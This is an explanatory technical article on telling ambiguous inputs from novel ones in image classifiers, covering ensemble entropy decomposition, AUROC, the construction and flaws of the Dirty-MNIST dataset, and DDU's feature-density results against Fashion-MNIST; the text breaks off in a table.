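# Experimental designs for separating input ambiguity from input novelty in classifiers

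## Ambiguous inputs, novel inputs and the scores used to tell them apart

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks that output a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To help users judge when to distrust a classifier, researchers compute uncertainty scores from these probabilities or from the network's internal activity. But a score can rise for quite different reasons, and users may not be able to tell which from the score alone.

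Suppose a classifier trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 9 receives three images: a clear 7, a shape with a half-closed loop that could be a 4 or a 9, and a photograph of a shoe. The 7 should get a low uncertainty score, and the other two should get higher scores for different reasons. The half-closed loop is ambiguous, and more handwriting samples will never settle which digit it is. The shoe is novel because nothing in the training data resembled it.

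*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks in which confusing ambiguous inputs with novel ones causes problems. In active learning, a program picks which unlabelled examples a human should label next, and picking hopelessly ambiguous images wastes the human's time. In the detection of novel inputs, a system that rejects every image that could be a 4 or a 9, as it would a picture of a shoe, discards valid digits.

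### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains no matter how much data is collected, because several labels are plausible for the same input. In the lecture *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala stresses that it belongs to the data and does not depend on the model. It is usually called irreducible, but Gala notes that this is true only while the data source stays fixed. A sharper camera, a second sensor or more careful annotators can remove some of it.

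Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more training data would reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts it with aleatoric uncertainty using the example of a weather forecaster. When she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty is roughly aleatoric. It is epistemic if her best estimate is 20% but she has too little data to trust that figure.

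Novel inputs are one cause of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, as the shoe does for the digit classifier. But a network can also have high epistemic uncertainty about in-distribution inputs. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows this on the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as truck, deer and airplane. Some of the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty are just unusual ones that the model had learned poorly, while those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty are mostly low-quality pictures that human annotators disagreed about.

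Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish novelty from epistemic uncertainty more sharply. The best possible novelty detector ranks inputs by their probability under the foreign source divided by their probability under the familiar one. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the amount of training data, whereas epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. They also constructed a one-dimensional problem in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of training points. A fitted predictor can go badly wrong in a region where the curve oscillates fast, although they had thinned out the training points in a different region. Good novelty detection is therefore fairly indirect evidence of a good epistemic estimate.

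### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, is the usual measure of how evenly probability is spread across the classes. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the classes, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Softmax entropy is the entropy of one network's output probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the network's raw outputs.

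A deep ensemble gives researchers more to work with. It consists of several networks that they train separately on the same data and whose predictions they average. The entropy of that average is the predictive entropy, and it splits exactly into two parts:

predictive entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, interpret the average entropy as the average spread of labels within each plausible prediction, and mutual information as the disagreement between those predictions. By convention, average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information for epistemic uncertainty.

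Two members and two classes are enough to see it work.

| Case | Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Confident and opposed | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

In both cases the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the predictive entropy is the same, ln 2 or 0.693 nats, but the split differs. The first row is the ideal result for the half-closed loop, where every network has learned that two labels are plausible. The second is the ideal result for the shoe, where training never constrained the networks and each extrapolated differently.

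A single network would make the second row look far more certain than the first, because either member of the second pair has an entropy of only 0.056. In the longer 2021 version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same predictive entropy and the ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least one member gives that input a lower softmax entropy than the other input. In their toy example with five networks, softmax entropy is reliably high only where classes overlap. In a gap without training data, it may be high or low, depending on the network.

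The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" overstate what the two terms measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that the average member entropy only estimates the entropy that would remain with infinite data, and that mutual information only estimates the part that would disappear. With finite data, both estimates can be far off. For example, if both members assigned the shoe a 0.99 probability of being a 7, mutual information would be zero and neither term would flag the image. The split is mathematically exact, but only experiments can show whether its parts track the two kinds of uncertainty.

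### Feature density, AUROC and rank correlation

Feature density is a way to look for novelty without an ensemble. Before a network produces its probabilities, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. One can fit a probability density to the features of all the training images and then evaluate it at a new image's features. If the network was trained on digits, the density should be high for a new digit and low for a shoe. Mukhoti and colleagues justify using this as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty by noting that a point in a low-density region would no longer be in one if it were added to the training set. The approach can fail because some networks map unfamiliar images onto the same features as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues' method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses feature density for novelty and softmax entropy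 for ambiguity, both from one network.

To compare such scores, researchers mostly rely on two statistics, and both look only at the order in which a score puts the inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the positives are two shoes, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and the negatives are three digits, with scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The first shoe scores above all three digits and the second scores above two. That is five of the six shoe–digit pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

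Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same inputs, and can be used when the inputs are not divided into positives and negatives. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an input's two ranks and *n* is the number of inputs. If one score orders five images A, B, C, D, E and another orders them A, C, B, D, E, only the ranks of B and C differ, by one place each, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

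Mucsányi and colleagues use AUROC to test whether scores are higher on OOD images. They use rank correlation to compare scores with disagreement among human annotators, because disagreement is a matter of degree. They also compute the rank correlation between a method's own aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Disentangled estimates each respond only to their own kind of uncertainty, so a high correlation between them suggests that the method has not separated the two. On ImageNet, they found correlations of 0.78 and above.

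### Four types of input

An experiment on disentanglement has to vary whether an input is clear or ambiguous independently of whether it is familiar or novel. These are the combinations for the digit classifier.

| | Clear: one label fits | Ambiguous: several labels fit, or none does |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A neat handwritten 7. Both scores should be low. | A handwritten shape between 4 and 9. The ambiguity score should be high, the novelty score low. |
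| **Novel** | A 7 in a photograph of a house number. The novelty score should be high, the ambiguity score low. | A shoe. The novelty score should be high; researchers disagree about the ambiguity score. |

The bottom row of the table follows a distinction in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) between novel images that have a well-defined label and novel images that have none. A test that compares neat 7s with shoes compares opposite corners of the table. Ambiguity and novelty may both differ between the two sets, so a score sensitive to either one will pass the test.

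Many standard tests have roughly this form, because the creators of the popular datasets worked hard to exclude ambiguous images. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) describes the process. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and they were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one. One of the creators then checked every label. For ImageNet, several online workers had to agree on an image before it was included.

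Aitchison models this as a rule of unanimity, under which an image is kept only if all *S* labellers agree. If each independently picks class *y* with probability *p<sub>y</sub>*, they all agree with probability Σ*p<sub>y</sub><sup>S</sup>*. With ten labellers, an image that each labels correctly 99% of the time is kept about 90% of the time. An image for which each labeller is equally likely to pick either of two classes is kept about 0.2% of the time. No real dataset followed the rule so strictly, but it explains why the familiar-and-ambiguous cell is nearly empty. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) swapped labels at random in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to restore some of the missing aleatoric uncertainty.

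Few CIFAR-10 test images are strongly ambiguous. Other researchers collected about 51 new labels for each image, and *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of them. However, even if each person had a 99% chance of labeling an image correctly, at least one of the 51 would get it wrong about 40% of the time. Many of the split votes therefore probably reflect one or two mistakes rather than strong ambiguity.

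An empty cell makes a confounded score, one that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, look better than it is. Suppose two neat digits have predictive entropies of 0.05 and 0.10, and two shoes have 0.50 and 0.60. The AUROC for detecting shoes is 100%. If two ambiguous digits with entropies of 0.55 and 0.69 are added, the shoe has the higher entropy in only five of the eight shoe-digit pairs. The AUROC falls to about 63%, although neither the classifier nor the score has changed.

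Mukhoti and colleagues state that, in general, predictive entropy is a good measure of one kind of uncertainty when the other is already known to be low. In their own tests on curated data, for example, ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected novel images (photographs of house numbers) with an AUROC of 97.7% using predictive entropy and 97.2% using mutual information. That test alone shows no benefit from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Of ten papers they sampled on the subject, only two tried mutual information as a novelty score, and none examined whether ambiguous images were confused with novel ones. They built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear digits with deliberately ambiguous ones, to test for this confusion.

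Mukhoti and colleagues hold that ambiguity is undefined for an input the data source would never produce, such as the shoe. They define ambiguity as the entropy of the label given the input. The probability of a label given an input is the probability of the two occurring together divided by the probability of the input, which is zero divided by zero if the source never produces shoes. On this view, a softmax entropy for the shoe is neither right nor wrong, and one should consult it only after the novelty score indicates that the image is not novel.

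Wang and Aitchison take the opposite position, counting the randomness in people's answers as aleatoric when no label is valid. People asked whether a picture of a radio shows a cat or a dog can only answer at random, and more data would not help because they already know what a radio is. Wang and Aitchison turned this idea into a training method that uses unlabelled ImageNet pictures as examples with no valid label. The method raised the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers to 97.3%, from 90.4% for a comparable network without the extra pictures. Because the familiar images in that test came from CIFAR-10, it could not show whether the method would also reject an ambiguous picture from the familiar source.

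The two camps are mostly answering different questions, one about what labels the data source would attach to an image and the other about what people would do if forced to choose. The first definition is safer for experiments because it limits the test of an ambiguity score to inputs for which a correct answer exists. It assumes a clear boundary between what a source can and cannot produce, but Gala's lecture includes supposedly OOD test images that contain a zebra, a tiger or a computer mouse, all classes the classifier had learned.

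## How Dirty-MNIST was built

MNIST contains 70,000 scanned handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Too few of them are ambiguous to test an ambiguity score. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) inspected by eye the 300 test images for which a standard classifier's predictions had the highest entropy, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The others were malformed shapes, or clear digits that the classifier had learned badly.

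Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) generated artificial ambiguous digits, which they called Ambiguous-MNIST, and mixed them with ordinary MNIST to make Dirty-MNIST. They introduced both datasets in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, the first version of their paper on DDU, and released the code notebook that generates the images. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST as the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible values for each weight.

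### Blending real digits

Averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 gives two faint digits on top of each other. To get a single shape somewhere between the two, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST. It consists of two networks: an encoder that compresses an image's 784 pixels into 32 numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder that turns 32 numbers back into an image.

The encoder maps each image to a small region of codes, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from a random point in that region, so nearby codes must decode to similar pictures. Training also pushes the codes of all the digits into one bell-shaped cloud around zero, which leaves few gaps between them. A point halfway between the codes of a 4 and a 9 therefore usually decodes to something that looks handwritten.

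For each blend, the code picks two, three or four different digit classes at random and takes one training image from each. It then decodes a weighted average of the images' latent vectors, using random weights that add up to 1. With a 4 and a 9, a 50–50 blend is as likely as a 90–10 one. The researchers also tried decoding random latent points, but thought the blends looked much better.

The decoder's output differed slightly from real MNIST in brightness. To correct this, Dirty-MNIST's creators ran all 60,000 training digits through the autoencoder, compared the pixel values with those of the originals, and adjusted the contrast by hand until the two distributions nearly matched.

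### Why low disagreement stands for ambiguity

Many blends are unusable because they look like either one clear digit or no digit at all. To filter these out, the researchers trained five LeNets, which are small digit-reading networks, on ordinary MNIST. They ran every blend through all five and kept those with predictive entropy of at least 0.05 nats, which removes the clearest digits, and mutual information of at most 0.05 nats, which is meant to remove blends that look like no digit.

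Separately trained networks tend to disagree about anything unlike their training data, such as a meaningless squiggle, and the second condition relies on this. If all five give similar odds of a 4 or a 9, the shape probably resembles both the 4s and the 9s they were trained on. The researchers wanted images that a person would recognise as a digit without being sure which one.

Here is how the two conditions treat four imaginary blends, when all the probability that does not go to 4 goes to 9.

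| Probability of a 4 from each of the five networks | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | Kept |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.041 | Kept |
| 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.095 | Discarded |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | Kept |

The entropy threshold is so low that an image still counts as ambiguous when all five networks assign a 99% probability to the digit 4, as the last row shows.

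The filter can make two kinds of error. Five networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes, so the filter can let through junk images for which all five give similarly uncertain predictions. It also removes ambiguous digits written in an unusual style, because the networks' predictions for those would differ. The remaining images are ambiguous but otherwise ordinary, which is the most convenient kind of ambiguity for an experiment.

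### Sampling by entropy

The researchers generated about 4.2 million images that passed both conditions. Nearly three quarters had an entropy below 0.19 nats, and only about 0.4% were above 0.69, the entropy of an even tie between two labels. A random selection would have consisted almost entirely of nearly clear digits.

To include more of the rare images, they divided the range from 0.05 to 1.6 nats into 50 bands and drew from each band in proportion to the number of images in it raised to the power 0.2. A band with 100,000 times as many images as another therefore contributes only ten times as many to the dataset. They drew slightly more than 6,000 images each for training and testing, then trimmed both sets to exactly 6,000.

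Before trimming, the test images had the following entropies.

| Predictive entropy (nats) | Share of test images | Equivalent odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.24 | 32% | Between 99–1 and 93–7 for two digits |
| 0.24–0.44 | 22% | Between 93–7 and 84–16 for two digits |
| 0.44–0.73 | 21% | From 84–16 to an even tie (0.69) or just beyond |
| 0.73–1.02 | 13% | At least three digits |
| 1.02–1.60 | 12% | At least three digits; an even three-way tie is 1.10 |

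The median entropy is about 0.41 nats, roughly what an 86–14 split between two digits would give, so the typical "ambiguous" image has one digit that is clearly more probable than the others. About a quarter of the images exceed 0.73 nats. Two labels alone can't produce an entropy above 0.69 nats, so the ensemble must have spread its probability over three or more digits for these images.

Boosting the rare images also produced duplicates. To choose an image, the code picks a random entropy value within a band and takes the image just below that value, so it takes the same images repeatedly when a band contains few. Only eight of the 4.2 million available images fell between 1.5 and 1.6 nats, yet the test set has 67 entries in that range, and the training set draws on the same eight images.

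This probably explains a flaw that Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) found when they audited the dataset in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. Of its 12,000 images, 1,392 were exact duplicates of others, and some images appeared in both the training and test sets. If the sampling is the cause, the duplicates are concentrated among the most ambiguous images. A novelty score would then have an unfair advantage on those images, because a test image that exactly copies a training image is not novel at all.

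### Ten labels for every image

A network learns that an image is ambiguous only if that image has conflicting labels. Dirty-MNIST gives each image ten labels, drawn at random from the average of the five LeNets' predicted probabilities. An image with a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 9 might get seven 4s and three 9s. It then appears in the training set ten times, once with each label.

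Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives the image a probability *q* of being a 4 and 1 − *q* of being a 9, its average loss over the ten copies, seven labelled 4 and three labelled 9, is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A network that answered 4 with 99% confidence would have a loss of 1.39, almost all of it from the three copies labelled 9. If the image had only one label, a large network could memorise it and become confident.

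However, ten draws only roughly approximate an image's label odds. An image with exactly even odds has about a one in three chance of getting a 7–3 split or something more lopsided. An image with 97–3 odds gets ten identical labels about 74% of the time. This may be why Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels.

The last step was to add ordinary MNIST, which gave Dirty-MNIST a training set of 60,000 clean items and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Training on this mixture makes ambiguous digits familiar to a network, so a good novelty score should stay low for new ones while the ambiguity score rises. The ambiguous images do little harm to ordinary digit recognition. A new ensemble of five LeNets, trained on the mixture, classified 99.08% of the clean test digits correctly.

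Dirty-MNIST has equal numbers of clean and ambiguous items, but the ambiguous half contains copies, so there are at least ten distinct clean images for every distinct ambiguous one. The documentation of the released package, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*, recommends splitting the ambiguous half only at multiples of ten, because otherwise copies of one image end up on both sides of the split. By default, the package also adds faint random noise to the images so that a program choosing training examples can't gain an unfair advantage by detecting the copies.

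### Differences between the notebook and the paper

The construction described in the paper differs from the code in several ways.

| | Notebook | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in each blend | Two to four | Two |
| Source of the label probabilities | Average of five networks | One network in the 2021 version, an ensemble in the 2023 version |
| Sampling by entropy | All classes together | Separately within each class |
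| Ambiguous training items | 6,000 images with ten labels each | 60,000 images |
| Ambiguous test items | 6,000 images with ten labels each | 10,000 images |
| Clean to ambiguous items in the test set | 1:6 | 1:1 |

The released package and the notebook both have 120,000 training items and 70,000 test items. Later researchers have used the dataset at this size. For example, the test set in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) has 10,000 clean items and 60,000 ambiguous ones.

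The proportion of clean to ambiguous digits in the test set can change a result considerably. In the usual novelty test, the familiar images are the whole Dirty-MNIST test set and the novel ones are clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. Suppose a score separates clothing from clean digits with an AUROC of 95%, and clothing from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 75%. With equal numbers of clean and ambiguous digits, the overall AUROC is 85%. With six ambiguous digits for every clean one, it falls to about 78%. Results from papers that used different versions of Dirty-MNIST are therefore not comparable unless each paper reports its proportions.

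The 60,000 ambiguous test items also come from only 6,000 images, each repeated ten times, and some of those 6,000 are themselves duplicates. A margin of error calculated as if all 60,000 items were independent will be far too narrow.

### Is the definition of ambiguity circular?

Weiss and colleagues study "supervisors", programs that watch a neural network and flag the inputs it is likely to get wrong. They object that Ambiguous-MNIST was built using uncertainty scores to decide which images are ambiguous, so testing uncertainty scores on it is circular. Scores similar to those used to select the images may perform unusually well on them, and other scores unusually badly.

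Mukhoti and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They discarded the networks that had filtered and labelled the images and trained new ones for their experiments. The new networks' predictions for the ambiguous images also had high entropy, whatever the network architecture.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the new networks learned from labels drawn from the old ones' probabilities and so were trained to make uncertain predictions on these images. Weiss and colleagues ran a better check by training networks of four different architectures on ordinary MNIST only. On average, these networks' predictions had about six times as much entropy on the ambiguous digits as on the clean ones. So the uncertainty is not specific to the five LeNets, although some of it could come from unfamiliarity, since these networks had never seen a blend.

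Ambiguous-MNIST can also be defended on statistical grounds. The researchers drew its labels at random from known probabilities, so a network trained on it faces real aleatoric uncertainty even if the probabilities came from a questionable source. The circularity is more of a problem for comparisons between methods. Every ambiguous image needed low mutual information under one ensemble, which should help other ensembles that use mutual information to tell these images from novel ones. Similarly, the minimum entropy requirement should help softmax entropy, the half of DDU that detects ambiguity. Feature density, the other half, played no part in the selection.

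The dataset's probabilities are not a record of how ambiguous people find the images. Pavlovic and colleagues asked about six people per image to relabel 2,484 of the images, and the most common label changed for about 33% of them, compared with about 3% for a similar sample of ordinary MNIST. The figure for the whole dataset is probably lower, because they deliberately included many images that a simple network found hard.

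Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess as an alternative that uses no classifier. They trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of digits so that the two digits' codes formed separate clusters, then generated images from codes in the gap between them. The label probabilities come from a part of the autoencoder that measures how well a code fits each cluster. Networks trained on a mixture of these images and ordinary digits ranked the right label first 53% of the time and in the top two 98% of the time, close to the ideal for two-way ties. The corresponding figures for Ambiguous-MNIST were 72% and 91%, but Weiss and colleagues deliberately selected near-ties, while Ambiguous-MNIST is meant to cover a range of ambiguity. Pavlovic and colleagues rejected AmbiGuess for their study because most of its images looked like half of one digit's pixels combined with half of another's. Avoiding the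 circularity seems to have made the images less realistic.

### Synthetic images and scanned ones

Dirty-MNIST's construction has another weakness, though this is an inference here and not a published finding. A decoder generated every ambiguous digit, while every clean digit is a scan of real handwriting. Variational autoencoders tend to produce slightly blurred images, and the brightness correction doesn't remove blur. A score that responded only to blur would therefore be higher for Ambiguous-MNIST than for MNIST, and could be mistaken for a measure of ambiguity.

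A common test is vulnerable to this problem. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, for example, measures aleatoric uncertainty by the AUROC for separating MNIST from Ambiguous-MNIST. Training can also encourage the shortcut. Decoded images have less consistent labels on average, so a network would reduce its training loss by predicting less confidently whenever an image looks decoded, although not by as much as it would by learning which images are ambiguous.

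Two checks would show whether a score detects synthetic images rather than ambiguity. The first is to take only the ambiguous half and calculate the rank correlation between the score and the entropy of the probabilities from which the labels were drawn. All the images in that half are synthetic, so a score that responds only to whether an image is synthetic would show little correlation. The second is to add clear synthetic digits, each with a single consistent label, to the training and test sets. The researchers had already produced suitable images when they ran all 60,000 MNIST training digits through the autoencoder to correct the brightness, but they left these images out of the dataset.

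## Testing density and entropy on Dirty-MNIST against Fashion-MNIST

Fashion-MNIST contains grey 28-by-28 pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST. Pairing it with Dirty-MNIST puts clear, ambiguous and novel images into one experiment. Mukhoti and colleagues used the pair to test whether DDU can tell the three apart with a single network. They trained the network only on digits, both clear and ambiguous, so every Fashion-MNIST image was new to it.

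### How DDU works

DDU starts with a network that keeps different images apart. If feature collapse gave a shoe the same features as a 7, no density fitted to those features could reveal that the shoe was novel. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore want the distance between two images' features to stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the images themselves:

*K<sub>L</sub>* · *d*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *d*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)) ≤ *K<sub>U</sub>* · *d*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)

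Here *f*(*x*) stands for the features of image *x*, *d* for a distance, and *K<sub>L</sub>* and *K<sub>U</sub>* for constants. The lower limit keeps the shoe away from the 7. The upper limit stops a trivial change, such as a slightly thicker pen stroke, from moving a digit far from the others.

Residual connections and spectral normalization encourage this behaviour. A residual connection adds a block's input back to its output, so the block turns *x* into *x* + *g*(*x*) and only has to learn the correction *g*. Spectral normalization caps how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. During training, it estimates the layer's largest stretching factor and shrinks the weights if that factor is above the cap.

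The residual connection and the cap together guarantee that inputs stay apart only when the cap is tight. If the outputs of *g* differ by at most half the distance between its inputs, two inputs that are 10 units apart will still be at least 5 units apart after the block. Mukhoti and colleagues chose a cap of 3 per layer for Dirty-MNIST because it worked best in cross-validation. With a cap that loose, *g* could cancel the difference between two inputs entirely, so experiments have to test whether the features stay apart.

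After training, DDU passes all the training images through the network once and records their features at the last convolutional layer. It computes the mean and covariance of the features for each class, where the covariance describes how widely they spread and how they vary together. This gives one Gaussian, or bell-shaped, density per digit. The density of a new image with features *z* is

*q*(*z*) = Σ *q*(*z*|*y*) *q*(*y*)

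where the sum runs over the classes, *q*(*z*|*y*) is the density under the Gaussian for class *y*, and *q*(*y*) is that class's share of the training images. No novel images are needed at any stage. The softmax entropy comes from the same network's ordinary output.

The two scores give three verdicts.

| Feature density | Softmax entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Ignored | Novel |
| High | High | Ambiguous |
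| High | Low | Clear |

Mukhoti and colleagues test density first because they consider ambiguity undefined for an input the data source would never produce. They set the density threshold so that 99% of the training images exceed it.

Whether a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 fails the density test depends on the training data, as a simplified example with a single feature shows. Suppose clear 4s cluster around 0, clear 9s around 10 and ambiguous digits around 5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, half of each class's training items are ambiguous, as in Dirty-MNIST.

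| Image | Feature | Density if trained on clear digits only | Density if trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous digit | 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.10 |
| Shoe | 30 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

If DDU were trained only on clear digits, it would reject a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 as novel. Adding such ambiguous digits to the training data, labelled 4 and 9, widens the Gaussians for both classes until they cover the gap between them. DDU can therefore recognise only the kinds of ambiguity that its training data contained.

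Mukhoti and colleagues argue that DUQ, an earlier single-network method, can't distinguish ambiguous images from novel ones. It scores an image by its distance from the nearest class centre, and the score falls so steeply with distance that a digit between two centres scores as low as a novel image.

### Results for three networks

Mukhoti and colleagues trained LeNet, the much deeper VGG-16, and ResNet-18 on Dirty-MNIST for 50 epochs. Only ResNet-18 has residual connections, and they trained it with spectral normalization, as DDU requires. The AUROCs measure how well the scores separate clothing from the mixed test digits.

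| Network | AUROC, feature density | AUROC, softmax entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 71.41% | 84.23% | 2.22% |
| VGG-16 | 89.01% | 84.04% | 2.11% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization (DDU) | 99.91% | 83.01% | 2.34% |

Softmax entropy detects clothing about equally well in all three networks. How well feature density detects it depends heavily on the network. In LeNet, density is a worse novelty score than entropy. The DDU network is the only one in which density separates clothing from digits almost perfectly.

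Histograms show that the errors come from overlapping scores. The entropies of the clothing pictures spread over nearly the whole range and overlap heavily with those of the ambiguous digits. In LeNet and VGG-16, the densities of clothing and digits overlap too. They hardly overlap in the DDU network, which rules out widespread feature collapse there, because a shoe with the same features as a 7 would also have the same density. As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, two images can have the same density without having the same features, so the overlap in LeNet and VGG-16 suggests feature collapse but does not prove it.

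The paper uses calibration error as a proxy for the quality of the ambiguity score. To compute it, one groups predictions by the network's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. An error of 2.34% means the two differ by about 2.3 percentage points on average.

Calibration error is a weak test of whether a network recognises ambiguity. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of clear digits, which a network always gets right, and ambiguous ones, which it gets right 60% of the time. If the network were 80% confident about every image, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish ambiguous digits from clear ones. The histograms are better evidence, because they show low entropy for most clear digits and higher entropy for ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues did not measure that separation, but later studies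 of Bayesian networks did.

### AUROC on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits

The familiar images in this test are a mixture, so the AUROC is an average. A randomly chosen digit is clear with probability *w* and ambiguous with probability 1 − *w*, which gives

pooled AUROC = *w* × AUROC against clear digits + (1 − *w*) × AUROC against ambiguous digits

The DDU network's 83% for softmax entropy is compatible with very different results on the clear and ambiguous digits. These possible splits are illustrative and assume equal numbers of each.

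| AUROC against clear digits | AUROC against ambiguous digits | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 92% | 74% | 83% |
| 100% | 66% | 83% |

In the first row, entropy is a mediocre novelty score for both clear and ambiguous digits. In the last row, it is perfect against clear digits but only moderately better than chance against ambiguous ones. Only the last row would show that entropy fails solely because it confuses ambiguity with novelty. The histograms suggest a gap of this kind, but its size is unknown. The released dataset has six ambiguous digits for every clear one, so if entropy scored perfectly against clear digits, its overall score would imply about 80% against ambiguous ones.

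A pooled AUROC close to 100% is much more informative. If feature density reaches 99.91% on an even mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, its AUROC must be at least 99.8% against each half. DDU's density therefore clearly separates ambiguous digits from clothing.

### Why softmax entropy is unreliable for novel images

Mukhoti and colleagues explain the weakness of softmax entropy with the earlier theorem about ensembles. In its full version, if the ensemble's mutual information is more than δ higher for one input than for another, and their predictive entropies differ by at most ε, then at least one member gives the first input a softmax entropy more than δ − ε lower than the second's.

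The proof uses only the split of predictive entropy described earlier. If two inputs have nearly equal predictive entropy and the first has more mutual information, the first must have lower average member entropy. At least one member's entropy must therefore differ between the inputs by at least as much as the average does.

Suppose the ensemble has a predictive entropy of 0.69 nats for both a shoe and a half-closed loop, with mutual information of 0.40 for the shoe and 0.02 for the loop. The average member entropy is then 0.29 for the shoe and 0.67 for the loop, so at least one member must have an entropy at least 0.38 nats lower for the shoe than for the loop. Someone who trains a single network in effect draws one member at random and can't know whether it has a gap that large.

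Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and showed them photographs of house numbers, which were novel to all of them. The distribution of softmax entropies differed considerably from one network to the next. For nearly all images, the entropy varied more across networks than they had predicted from the averaged prediction and the mutual information alone.

The theorem compares inputs with similar predictive entropy, such as a shoe and an ambiguous digit, and applies only where the ensemble disagrees more about the novel input. It implies little about a shoe and a clear 7, so it does not show that softmax entropy cannot detect novelty in general. Entropy often works well when few images are ambiguous. A single residual network trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.4% using softmax entropy alone.

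### Why DDU doesn't read ambiguity from the Gaussians

The Gaussians that supply the density could also be used to compute the entropy, since dividing *q*(*z*|*y*) *q*(*y*) by *q*(*z*) gives a probability for each class. DDU instead computes the entropy from the softmax output because of what Mukhoti and colleagues call an objective mismatch.

A good ambiguity score needs accurate label probabilities (a low average of −ln *q*(*y*|*z*)), and a good novelty score needs an accurate density (a low average of −ln *q*(*z*)). Fitting one Gaussian to each class minimises the sum of these two averages. At that minimum, a small change to the Gaussians that lowers one average generally raises the other. One Gaussian per class can minimise both at once only if the classes form separate clusters, but ambiguous digits fill the space between clusters.

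The Gaussians for 4 and 9 have to overlap broadly to express that a shape could be either digit, but they also have to fit the training digits tightly to describe where those digits lie. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this conflict on artificial data with two features, three classes and 4% wrong labels.

| What the Gaussians were fitted for | Label loss | Density loss |
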